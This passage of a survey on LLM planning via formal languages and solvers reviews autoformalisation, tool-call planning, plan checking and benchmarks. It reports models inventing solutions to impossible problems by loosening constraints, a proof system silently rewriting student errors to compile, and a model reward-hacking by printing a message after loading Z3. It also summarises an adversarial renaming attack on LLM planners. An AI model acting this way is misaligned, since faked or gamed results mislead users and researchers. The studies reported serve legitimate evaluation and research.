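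In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one with a yellow block beside them, and the goal is to put the blue block on the red one. This takes four actions. The extra sentence requires the robot to move the yellow block immediately after the red one, which raises the total to six.

The rule that the robot must pick up the yellow block immediately after the red one lands is short in logic, like the rule that every pickup is immediately followed by a stack. But ordinary PDDL can't refer to the next action, so the model has to add a fact such as "yellow is due", make it true whenever the red block lands and false when the robot picks up the yellow one, and forbid every other action while it is true. This affects the whole description, and if the model leaves out even one action, the plan can break the rule.

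Adding a sentence often halved the share of correct plans. This happened whether models planned directly or formalised the task, and in all four formal languages: PDDL, PDDL3, Z3 code and linear temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually", tried only on the coin game). Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, lost around 30%.

PDDL beat Z3 code in most cases, even though rules like the one above are awkward to express in PDDL. PDDL3 did worse than plain PDDL, although it has a section for rules about the whole course of a plan and so should have suited these requirements best. The main reason was that the models made more syntax errors in PDDL3. When the models could revise their code after error messages, the remaining errors were mainly errors of meaning, such as omitting a fact that the rule needed.

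Huang and colleagues also replaced all the names in the blocks world with meaningless ones. Formalising still performed well with these names, but adding the extra sentence cut its performance by two thirds or more.

The evaluation scored the plans, not the code, so a wrong description of the task counted as a success if it happened to produce a valid plan. The paper calls the rate of such successes negligible because a check of 20 cases found none. That is too confident, since a check of that size would still find none about one time in eight if the true rate were 10%.

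### Why the target language matters

*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares two target languages on tasks where several actions can run at once. The languages are PDDL 2.1, the version of PDDL with durations, and a scheduling format for CP-SAT. Each of the 600 problems gives between 5 and 100 steps, their durations, and which steps must finish before others start. The answer is a schedule with the shortest possible total time. The table shows the share of correct schedules, averaged over four models.

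| Steps | Direct planning | PDDL 2.1 | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 13% | 93% |
| 10 | 83% | 12% | 99% |
| 20 | 70% | 8% | 99% |
| 50 | 19% | 6% | 97% |
| 100 | 5% | 0% | 83% |
| Average over all 12 sizes | 40% | 5% | 94% |

The drop to 83% at 100 steps is almost entirely due to GPT-5-mini, which scored 41%, while the other three models scored at least 94%.

In the CP-SAT format, "step 2 before step 4" is a single entry that names the two steps. In PDDL, the model has to declare a fact such as "step 2 is done", make it an effect of step 2 and a precondition of step 4, and include it in the goal so that the planner can't skip step 2. All of these have to agree. The 100-step problems have about 270 such orderings.

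A five-step cake recipe requires sifting before whisking, whisking before baking, and preheating the oven before greasing the pans. The shortest schedule that meets these requirements takes 53 minutes. When GPT-5-mini translated the recipe into PDDL, it also required the oven and the pans to be ready before baking. This is sensible in a kitchen, but the task didn't include this requirement. The planner therefore returned a schedule that was executable but took 62 minutes.

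Zhang and colleagues then tested the models' understanding of the text separately from their ability to write the formal language. The models wrote a plain list of steps, durations and orderings, and an ordinary program converted it into the formal language.

| Who writes the formal description | PDDL 2.1 | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | 0.1% | 83.4% |
| A program, from the model's list | 79.3% | 92.8% |
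| A program, from a correct list | 83.9% | 100.0% |

The models evidently interpreted most of the tasks correctly but lost information when they wrote PDDL. Even with a correct list, the conversion to PDDL and the planner OPTIC failed on 16% of tasks (last row).

The scores for PDDL may be somewhat too low, because the full check may be too strict. The PDDL files led to the right total time in about 45% of cases, but only 5% of the schedules passed the full check. Silent errors explain part of this gap, since a planner can find the right time while ignoring some orderings. But in the paper's example of an incomplete goal, the goal does list all five steps as done, only under different names from the ones the check requires.

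CP-SAT's advantage also depends on the kind of task. The model essentially fills in a form, which the researchers' code turns into constraints. The form has no place for a robot's position or what the robot is holding. On ten older kitchen tasks where these details matter, the CP-SAT version solved none, while PDDL solved 17.5% on average. When the researchers removed the details from the tasks, CP-SAT solved 98.8% and PDDL 51.1%.

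For the coding agent, such a form would need only two orderings, "patch before test" and "test before deploy", but whoever fills it in has already found the plan. PDDL and clauses are harder to write because they describe what each action does and leave the solver to work out the order.

### Descriptions too long to write out

A short request can describe a very large problem. "There are 10,000 blocks, and all the even-numbered ones are in one stack" is one sentence, but a PDDL file has to list what each block rests on, which takes 10,000 facts, not counting the goal. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that standard test problems hide this difficulty because their texts already list the facts one by one, much as the PDDL file does.

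Long lists can be hard even when the model only has to copy them. On blocks-world problems that listed every fact, Gemini 3 Flash wrote correct files for up to 100 blocks. The older Qwen2.5-Coder stayed above 70% correct up to 80 blocks but fell to 30% at 100. Its errors included missing goals and extra initial facts, both of which can go undetected. When Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder one sentence at a time and joined the resulting lines, it got every 100-block problem right.

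That doesn't help when one sentence in the request stands for thousands of facts. For such requests, Jiang and colleagues have the model write a short Python program that prints the PDDL file. A loop over the even numbers produces the whole stack, and 10,000 blocks need no more code than ten. They call this a higher-order formaliser.

They tested it on 270 compactly worded problems from four domains, with the correct action descriptions supplied. The strongest models stayed at 100% with this method as the problems grew. Writing the file directly usually became less reliable with size, though the strongest models held up well in some domains. In one, where a kitchen makes sandwiches for children, these models still got 80% and 90% right with 300 children, but couldn't finish the file for 1,000. Writing the file directly also took up to nearly four times as many reasoning tokens on large problems.

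A generator program can also be wrong, and one faulty line then affects many facts. In the sandwich problems, all the errors the researchers examined in Qwen2.5-Coder's programs were in the loop that assigns children to tables. In one case, the groups should have started with child 2, with child 1 joining the last group, but the loop started with child 1. The resulting file is valid PDDL, so a planner would accept it and send some sandwiches to the wrong table.

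The method also leaves the planner with just as much work. The planner often ran out of time on the large files, so Jiang and colleagues scored the files by comparing them with correct ones. Their results show that models can describe very large problems, but not that planners can solve them.

### Solver messages

Returning the solver's error message to the model works well for visible errors. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, about a quarter of Claude's Z3 programs contained errors, mainly mismatched data types, which Z3 reports. In Amonkar and colleagues' tests, up to five rounds of revision removed most crashes and most cases of "no plan". Revision had no effect on wrong plans, because they don't trigger it.

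Error messages can cause silent errors. If a task is impossible, "no solution" is the right answer, but a language model may treat it as a fault and loosen the constraints until the solver finds a solution. Sarkar's benchmark had 14 impossible problems. When given only the solver's message, DeepSeek-V3.2, the weaker of the two models, invented solutions for 79% of them.

This fell to 7% when the model received an unsatisfiable core with no unneeded constraints. The prompt also explained that either the problem was impossible or one of these constraints misstated the text. For one staff roster, the core contained the requirement for the last day and the six workers' shift limits. The model identified the last-day requirement as stricter than the text and corrected it. Gemma 4 never invented a solution with either kind of feedback. A core exists only if the constraints contradict each other,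 so it can't help with "patch, deploy".

*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar problem with mathematical proofs. The system translates students' proof steps into the formal language Lean and revises each translation until it compiles. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the system corrected it to get the code to compile, so the translation no longer matched what the student had written.

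### Building the description through checked steps

Szeider's MCP Solver has an agent build its encoding in small, checked pieces. *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, by Saraiva and Kirste, applies the same approach to planning problems. Its tools let a language model declare an object, an initial fact or a goal, and undo a declaration. The Unified Planning library stores the problem and rejects any call that doesn't fit it, such as one stating a fact about an undeclared object. After each change, the model receives the full updated problem.

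The tests covered 2,550 problems from the blocks world, logistics and Rovers, where vehicles explore a planet. With the new method, Qwen 3.5 made errors in 6 descriptions and GPT-OSS in 15. When the models wrote PDDL files directly, Qwen 3.5 made errors in about 180 problems (7.06%) and GPT-OSS in about 141 (5.53%). The new method did equally well on large and small problems.

The library rejected 1,612 of 92,845 tool calls, and 43% of the rejected calls would have made the description wrong. The checking seems to matter more than working in small steps. The models could also submit a whole problem in one checked call, and 99.5% of the runs where they did so ended with a correct description.

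The library can't detect a false statement that has the right form. It would accept "the bug is fixed" as an initial fact even if the bug remained. Most of the remaining errors were missing or extra initial facts. Saraiva and Kirste supplied the action descriptions, so the models could not leave out an effect. The requests followed fixed templates and contained all the information the models needed.

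The model had to compare its description with the request once more before the planner ran. Saraiva and Kirste consider this check unimportant because it corrected a wrong description in only 2.7% of runs. But only 0.4% of runs ended with an error, so if the 2.7% refers to all runs, the check caught most of the errors that reached it. Unlike the library, it can catch silent errors, at least when the request states every fact.

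Small edits also help when a task changes during execution. In Zhang and colleagues' kitchen tasks with new orders and delays, CP-SAT's accuracy was 46.1% when the model rewrote the whole schedule description after each event. It rose to 84.5% when the model changed only the constraints each event affected and a program tracked finished and running actions.

### Checking the meaning

Catching a silent error requires comparing the result with the original request. *SatIR* (2026), a system that matches patients to clinical trials, has a language model compare each formal requirement with its source after the solver has accepted it. The model checks for errors such as reversed conditions and missing qualifiers. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) has a model write several outlines and a program from each. If the programs give different answers, at least one is wrong, but programs that agree may all share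 the same mistake.

A reviewer can check the plan instead of the constraints. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) let an agent write both the action descriptions and the problem from a general description in words. A second language model reviews the resulting plan. It sees the original task but not the PDDL, so the agent's formalisation can't mislead it. The table shows the results for 106 problems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash in both roles.

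| Outcome | With plan review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid PDDL | 0 | 3 |
| No plan found | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong plan | 9 | 28 |
| Problem solved | 95 | 73 |

Most of the gain came from correcting wrong plans, which no solver message would have revealed. The review helped most in a domain where a robot moves rings between pegs, raising success from 40% to 93%. The agent's descriptions often allowed the robot to take a ring from under another, and the reviewer could see this in the plan. In the Tower of Hanoi, however, success fell from 85% to 75%. The review roughly doubled the number of output tokens. It also depends on a capable reviewer, since with Gemma 4 31B, 31 of the 106 plans were still wrong.

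Reviewing one plan reveals only the errors that affect that plan. To catch more, someone can write a few plans that should work and a few that should fail, and have a program run them against the description. For the coding agent, three test plans are enough to expose all six errors in the table: "patch, test, deploy" should work, while "patch, deploy" and "deploy" should fail. If the description omits that patches invalidate test results, "patch, deploy" works, which reveals the mistake before the agent acts. Someone who knows the task has to write the tests, because a model that omits this effect from the description may also write a test that treats "patch, deploy" as valid.

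Zhang and colleagues recommend that people check generated descriptions before relying on them, but they didn't measure how many errors people find. A missing effect is hard to spot because the reader has to think of something that isn't there. Long descriptions are also hard to check, since nobody will read 10,000 facts carefully. A twenty-line program that generates the facts is much easier to review, and so is a list of what each action changes. An engineer reading that list could ask why patching doesn't affect the tests.

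## Planning tool calls, checking plans and generating test tasks

The coding agent shipped untested code because a language model had described its actions wrongly. An agent that uses tools already has part of a correct description, because each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable list of the inputs it requires and sometimes the values it returns. A program can turn each schema into an action, with the required inputs as preconditions and the returned values as effects. The user's request becomes the goal.

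### A booking with three tools

Suppose a user wants a flight to Lisbon on 3 March and wants a colleague to receive the itinerary by email. The agent has three tools.

| Tool | Required inputs | Returned values |
|---|---|---|
| find_flight | destination, date | flight number, price |
| book_flight | flight number, passenger name | booking reference |
| send_itinerary | booking reference, email address | confirmation |

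The user has already supplied the destination, the date, the name and the email address. Let N stand for "the agent has a flight number", R for "the agent has a booking reference" and C for "the agent has a confirmation". These are the clauses for booking in step *t*:

$$\lnot \text{book}_t \lor N_t, \qquad \lnot \text{book}_t \lor R_{t+1}, \qquad R_t \lor \lnot R_{t+1} \lor \text{book}_t$$

The last one, a frame axiom, stops the solver from using a booking reference that no tool returned. With C as the goal, the formula has no solution at horizon 2 and exactly one at horizon 3: find, book, send.

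This is an easy planning problem because no call makes a fact false. For example, the agent still has the flight number after using it. A program can find a plan without search by repeatedly adding every tool whose inputs are available, until the goal is among the returned values. The program must search when one call can undo what another needs, or when the user wants as few calls as possible.

If the user adds that the flight may cost at most 300 dollars, the translation can't guarantee that the plan stays within this limit, because the price is unknown until find_flight has run. If the encoding leaves the price open, the solver can set it to 0 dollars, just as it chose tails for the coin. If the encoding records only that a price is available, the plan books the flight whatever it costs. Either way, something other than the planner has to compare the price with the budget after the search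 and before the booking.

A request for two flights causes a different problem. If the user wants to go to Lisbon and then to Porto, one call to find_flight already makes N true, so the planner can meet the goal without searching for the second flight.

Values that only the user knows are easier to handle. *Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) adds an "ask" action for each one, which makes the value available. In one example, a 25-line workflow for a business trip gets four values from the user and calls tools for the taxis, the flight and the hotel. It doesn't check whether the flight and hotel together cost less than 1,500 until the second-to-last line. If the earlier calls make real bookings, an over-budget trip is already booked when the check fails.

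### Finding the order of the calls

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) presents CGAP, a system that plans with available values in this way and leaves the values themselves to a later stage. A program compiles the tool catalogue into PDDL, matching the outputs of one tool to the inputs of another by name. A language model reads the request and lists the results the user wants, but not the steps towards them. Each result becomes a separate goal that only a new call can achieve. A classical planner then finds a shortest plan by breadth-first search, which tries all plans of one step, then two steps, and so on.

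In their example, a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The planner returns five actions: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. But the request takes seven calls, because Nice and Tuesday each need a separate lookup.

A language model adds the missing calls during execution. When it reaches the forecast for Nice and no earlier response contains the coordinates of Nice, it proposes another lookup, and a program accepts the proposal only if the rest of the plan remains valid. For each input of a call, the language model points to a passage in the conversation or a field in an earlier response, and the program copies the value from there. This prevents invented values, but the program would still accept the coordinates of Paris for a forecast about Nice. A language model checks each result against the request and should notice such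 a mistake, but only after the call has run, which may be too late if the call makes a payment.

If the search visits every reachable state without finding a plan, no sequence of calls that passes the program's checks can fulfil the request. This is a stronger result than an unsatisfiable formula at one horizon, but it holds only for the catalogue as compiled. Shrestha and colleagues did not measure how often CGAP obtains this result.

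They compared CGAP with a plain agent that calls tools in a loop. The table gives both scores in percent, with the plain agent's first.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox (120 conversations about a device whose settings matter) | 52.3 / 81.2 | 58.6 / 83.1 | 72.4 / 86.3 |
| ComplexFuncBench (250 requests to travel services) | 47.6 / 58.0 | 53.2 / 64.0 | 60.8 / 66.0 |
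| BFCL multi-turn (200 conversations) | 34.0 / 52.0 | 48.0 / 62.0 | 56.5 / 62.5 |
| τ²-bench retail (114 customer-service tasks) | 47.4 / 61.4 | 33.3 / 44.7 | 64.9 / 73.7 |

Only part of this gain comes from the planner. When a language model ordered the calls instead and the rest of CGAP stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b lost between 4.4 and 16.8 points. GPT-5 mini, the strongest of the three models, lost at most 4.8 points, and the loss was clear only on ToolSandbox. Most of GPT-5 mini's improvement over the plain agent must therefore come from other parts of CGAP, such as the checks on inputs and results.

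The search also matters less than the compiled model. Shrestha and colleagues replaced the search with a simpler program that works backwards from the goals and ignores everything that a call makes false. With gpt-oss-20b, this made no clear difference to the overall score on any benchmark. But the search scored 8.9 points higher on one group of ToolSandbox tasks, in which a call works only if a setting is right. For example, sending a message requires cellular service. Only ToolSandbox has actions that make facts false in the compiled model, so the result fits the booking example, where no search was needed.

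The rules about settings were not in the tool schemas, so the researchers wrote them by hand. Adding the same rules as notes in a plain agent's prompt raised its score on these tasks from 62.8% to 79.6%, while CGAP reached 98.4%. CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

The compiled model is ordinary PDDL, so a SAT-based planner could solve it too. But systems that plan an agent's tool calls with a plain SAT solver are rare, if any exist, probably because these plans are short and seldom involve conflicts, so a simple search finds them quickly and a SAT solver would add little. Related solvers are used for similar tasks. For example, the programs in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* call a MaxSAT solver to choose schedules and sets. Other tool planners use no solver. *GRAFT* (2026) trains a language model on a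 graph of which tool may follow which, and the model then generates the whole sequence of calls itself.

### When a step fails or a request is impossible

In some systems each planned action is a call to another language-model agent, which makes the action's effects harder to predict. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical PDDL planner to plan a conference trip. The plan contains steps such as "book a flight", and a booking agent chooses the flight using prices and times that the planner doesn't have. A flight that looks best by itself may arrive too late for the taxi, so the booking agent also receives information about the later steps.

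The system built by Daneshi and colleagues repeats tool calls that fail. If a call succeeds but breaks the plan, for instance because two bookings overlap, a language model updates the PDDL description to match what has happened, and the planner makes a new plan. The paper demonstrates this on travel booking but doesn't measure how often it works.

*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* describes an industrial assistant that uses an SMT planner. A database describes what each machine in a modular production plant can do and within which limits, and a program translates this database and the user's goal into constraints. One language-model agent sorts incoming messages into questions, planning requests and breakdown reports. Five others look up machines, call the planner, explain its answer, propose changes and carry them out. The user must approve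 every change to the database.

One request specified a product depth of 2 millimetres, but the drilling module accepts only 5 to 10. The request also specified a station that didn't match the one available. The assistant used the planner's list of conflicting constraints to explain both problems and propose a depth of 5 millimetres and a different station. After a user reported that the conveyor was defective, the assistant removed it from the database, and the planner found a plan with other machines.

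The researchers tested the assistant on 23 cases, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It handled 9 of 10 questions about the plant, all 4 feasible requests and 3 of 4 infeasible ones. In the remaining infeasible case, the drilling request, it made a poor proposal in two of five runs, setting the destination of a transport step to the station where the product already was. This removed the conflict between the constraints, but the planner then left out the transport that the user had asked for.

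All five cases in which the assistant had to repair the database and replan counted as successes. But the criteria required only that the approved change went through and that the planner then found a plan. The repair that dropped the transport would also have met these criteria, so the perfect score doesn't show that users got what they wanted.

### Why checking is cheaper than finding

A checker needs much less computation than a planner because the plan already fixes all the action variables. For example, given the plan "patch, deploy" and the coding agent's correct formula for horizon 2, unit propagation works out every fact from the initial state onwards. It makes T₁ false, which violates ¬deploy₁ ∨ T₁, and the violated clause identifies the missing precondition.

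Checking a plan requires no guesses and takes time roughly proportional to the length of the formula. A planner, however, has to find a valid plan among many possible sequences. With 20 tools and ten steps, there are 21¹⁰ of them, or about 17 trillion, if steps may be empty. A checker can also skip the formula and simulate the plan using the action descriptions.

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses such a program for simulated household robots. The program is about 250 lines of hand-written rules, with no SAT solver, SMT solver or planner. Its state records where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. To pick something up, for example, the robot must have found an object and its hand must be empty. If a language model plans to take a potato out of a closed fridge, the program blocks the step and returns the reason, and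 the model rewrites only the rest of that part of the plan.

Checking a plan took 0.008 milliseconds. The rules blocked 206 actions across four language models and 38 tasks. The share of steps the simulator accepted rose by about 11 percentage points for a planner that wrote its plan in one go. More structured planners gained less, and their gains were not statistically significant.

On a separate benchmark with its own simulator, the check raised the share of executable plans by about 3.6 percentage points for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the share fell by 1.5 points for a model with 14 billion. Checking preconditions rules out impossible steps, but an executable plan can still do the wrong thing, and the share of plans that reached the goal did not rise for any of the models.

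Inapplicable actions were the main problem in the October 2026 tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, where the first one ended the attempt. Agents that acted step by step failed this way in about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks. The agents could look up the current state at any time but did so before only 7.3% of their actions.

A second language model that reviewed every proposed action barely helped. Inapplicable actions still ended 66% of the attempts, compared with 67% without the reviewer, and 15% now ran out of calls. The reviewer saw the same history as the agent and couldn't look up the state either. A rule-based check like SAGE's would have caught all of these actions, given the correct rules and state. The researchers didn't test whether the agents would then have found a better action.

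### Translating a written plan for a model checker

If a plan and its rules exist only in prose, someone has to formalise both before a program can check them. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had a language model translate them for NuSMV, a model checker. A model checker is a program that tests whether every possible run of a system has a required property. NuSMV can do this in several ways. One of them, bounded model checking, uses a SAT solver to look for a run of *k* steps that breaks the property:

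$$\text{Init}(s_0) \land \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} \text{Trans}(s_i, s_{i+1}) \land \lnot\text{Prop}(s_0, \dots, s_k)$$

This is the planning formula with the goal replaced by a property violation, so a satisfying assignment describes a failure instead of a plan. A fixed plan has only one run, so the solver again has nothing to search for.

The table shows how often the verdict "valid" or "invalid" was right on a simplified version of PlanBench, a set of planning tests.

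| Language model | Translation and NuSMV | No usable translation | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 34.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

The figures for NuSMV leave out plans without a usable translation. If those count as errors, GPT-5's score falls to about 89%. Both models therefore did better when they judged the plans themselves, and GPT-5 took a third of the time. With NuSMV, GPT-5 mostly erred by rejecting valid plans, so the plans it accepted were nearly always valid.

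The translation can accept invalid plans, a weakness that doesn't show in these scores. As described in the paper, a precondition controls only whether an action's effects occur, so an action whose precondition fails does nothing and the run continues. The coding agent's plan "test, patch, test, deploy" would therefore pass, although the agent can't carry out its first step. A plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it would also pass, because the goal only has to hold at some point during the run.

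### Puzzles with known answers

Solvers can also produce test tasks with known answers. This is simplest for puzzles without time steps, where a single unsatisfiable formula proves that no solution exists.

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,100 such puzzles. A program generates a random formula, and a SAT solver determines whether it is satisfiable. GPT-4o then invents a story and turns each clause into a sentence. In one puzzle, three musicians choose whether to play jazz, rock, both or neither, and a clause becomes "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz". The question is whether all the conditions can be true at once.

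To catch bad translations, a language model turns the sentences back into a formula, and the solver checks that the answer is unchanged. Human reviewers of 100 examples found that 97% of the translations were right. In one wrong translation, "not A or B" had become "if not A, then B".

In 2025 the best model, o4-mini, got 89.4% of the puzzles right, but only 65.0% of the unsatisfiable ones with more than 30 clauses, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o got 81.1% of the satisfiable puzzles of that size right and 18.9% of the unsatisfiable ones, so it answered "satisfiable" about four times out of five whether or not the puzzle was satisfiable.

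In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) found the same bias with bare formulas and designed a test that exposes it. The test uses pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, labelled by the SAT solver MiniSat. A language model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both formulas correctly, so a model that always answers "satisfiable" scores zero.

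Scores on SATBench have since risen. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) report 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna on 525 of the puzzles. The highest score, 97.2%, came from Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model that they trained to write programs for SAT, SMT and other solvers.

Their training used the fact that every puzzle comes with its original formula. An encoding that misstates a task can normally go unnoticed, but here Z3 can compare the language model's formula *F* with the original *G*. The two are equivalent if

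$$(F \land \lnot G) \lor (\lnot F \land G)$$

is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment satisfies one and not the other. The model earned a reward for an equivalent formula as well as for the right answer. Without the reward for equivalence, it sometimes wrote programs that loaded Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to earn the smaller reward for running a solver. The share of correct encodings fell from 94.0% to 80.6%, and the share of right answers from 97.2% to 91.2%.

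### Workflows and impossible tasks

SATBench puzzles have no actions, so high scores on them don't show that a model can plan. Kang's generator, NL2Flow, produces planning problems about tools. It varies the number of tools (two to five), the inputs and outputs of each, the number of goals, and how often one tool's output is another's input. It writes each problem as both a prose description and a PDDL file. The classical planner K* finds the shortest plans, which had at most eight steps in a set of 2,296 problems.

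Llama 3.1 405B did best on the solvable problems, producing valid plans for about 85% of them and shortest plans for 69%. All the models Kang tested had trouble recognising unsolvable problems, in which a tool needs a value that the user can't supply and no other tool returns. The models are older open ones and the problems are small by design, so the scores mainly show where such models fail.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made their ten impossible tasks by slightly changing solvable ones. For example, they removed the only truck in a destination city, or required a tower in which every block stands on another. Without using SAT, they found the shortest plan for each solvable task by breadth-first search over the reachable states and checked every answer with VAL, a standard plan validator.

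The systems rarely recognised that these tasks were impossible. Systems that wrote out whole plans gave 22 correct verdicts, 13 of them on the same task, in which a robot can't use either of its grippers. The systems wrongly declared a task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks.

The researchers chose models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o, so newer models may well do better. Still, the systems they tested raised almost no false alarms because they hardly ever judged a task impossible. A benchmark without impossible tasks can't detect this, because always attempting a plan doesn't lower a system's score. In practice, such an agent may carry out several real actions before it reaches one it can't take. When the agents in this study acted step by step and failed to recognise an impossible task, about nine in ten attempts ended with an inapplicable action.

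## Planning without a SAT solver

A language model that could write correct plans by itself would not need clauses, a horizon or a solver. In 2022 and 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that language models could not reliably produce valid plans, even in standard test domains. When the researchers renamed the actions, success fell almost to zero. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were recalling plans from training data (*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, 2026).

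### Writing the plan directly

Results from newer models have overturned that finding. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The blocks-world problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in a common earlier test set. The models received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. Any valid plan counted, and the validator VAL checked every plan the models wrote.

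The table shows how many problems each system solved. In the last column, random strings replace the names of all actions, facts and objects.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu (planner) | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (floor tiles) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (elevators) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
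| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (of 360) | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, and GPT-5 matched the older planner LAMA, which solved 204 problems. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-4.1 only 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer among the strongest models, so current ones would probably do better.

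Language models did best in domains where a plan repeats a simple pattern, such as Childsnack and Spanner, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved almost twice as many Rovers problems as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using the better of these two systems in each domain would solve 279 problems.

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. Memory could explain some of the problems Gemini still solved, because its reasoning shows that it often recognised a domain from its structure alone. But it never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner under random names, and it solved seven fewer problems across those four domains, the same drop as across the four it did recognise.

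The three planners in the comparison don't use SAT, and they didn't have to find a shortest plan, the task on which SAT has its clearest advantage over heuristic search. The models started from complete PDDL files, so the results don't show how well they plan from a vague request. The models also needed far more computation than the planners, which typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1, another model in the test, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory.

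Small models are still behind. Göbel and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, 102 blocks-world problems with a three-minute limit for each.

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 85.3% | – |
| Haiku, whole plans | 63.7% | 44,705 |
| Haiku, one action at a time | 66.7% | 254,796 |

The figure for whole plans includes retries, because Haiku started again whenever a checker rejected its plan. It made a median of 15 attempts on the problems it never solved. When Haiku chose one action at a time, a simulator showed it each new state and let it go back to the beginning. This may be why working step by step did not lower success here, although it did in the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, where one inapplicable action ended the attempt.

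On problems that every method solved, Haiku's plans were usually shorter than Fast Downward's, even when Fast Downward used its remaining time to shorten its own. Göbel and colleagues suspect that Haiku reproduced memorized solutions, since these are well-known competition problems.

### Misleading names

Random names are a fairly mild test because nobody has chosen them to mislead. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. The rules of the task stay the same, and a symbolic solver confirms that each renamed problem still has a solution.

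The table shows how often DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on three easy tasks described in ordinary language: unlocking a door, going to an object, and the blocks world. LLMFP is the system by Hao and colleagues in which a language model writes code for the solver Z3.

| Task | Method | Original names | Random words | Adversarial names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | Direct planning | 83% | 73% | 14% |
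| | LLMFP | 98% | 93% | 3% |
| Go to an object | Direct planning | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| | One action at a time | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Blocks world | Direct planning | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| | LLMFP | 72% | 36% | 30% |

In the worst cases, success fell by more than 70 percentage points. A solver alone doesn't prevent this, because the language model has to understand the names before it can write the constraints. On the door task, LLMFP's success rate fell more than direct planning's.

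DeepSeek-R1 could usually work out what the misleading names stood for when the researchers asked it to, and it planned well again when they rewrote the object task using its translations. A simple precaution would therefore be to have the model translate unfamiliar names before planning. The misleading names were optimised to cause failure and used against models from 2025. A normal tool catalogue is unlikely to contain such names, so the random-word column is a better guide to ordinary use.

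Partial renaming also hurts performance. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names of the facts in blocks-world problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% when all the names had changed. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed plans and more actions that it could not take.

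### Solving the formula without a solver

A language model could also try to solve a SAT formula itself. Researchers often test this with random formulas that have three literals per clause. With few clauses, nearly every such formula is satisfiable, and with many, nearly none is. The switch comes at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where SAT solvers also need the most time. (Mathematicians had long conjectured that such a sharp threshold exists for every clause length, and Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, explains a proof that an OpenAI model found in 2026.)

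*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, April 2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models were right only about 10% of the time near this threshold. The formulas had at most ten variables, so a program could try every assignment, at most 1,024 of them. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did better on these hard formulas than the other models did on easy ones. It tried values, followed their consequences and went back after a contradiction, much as a simple SAT solver does.

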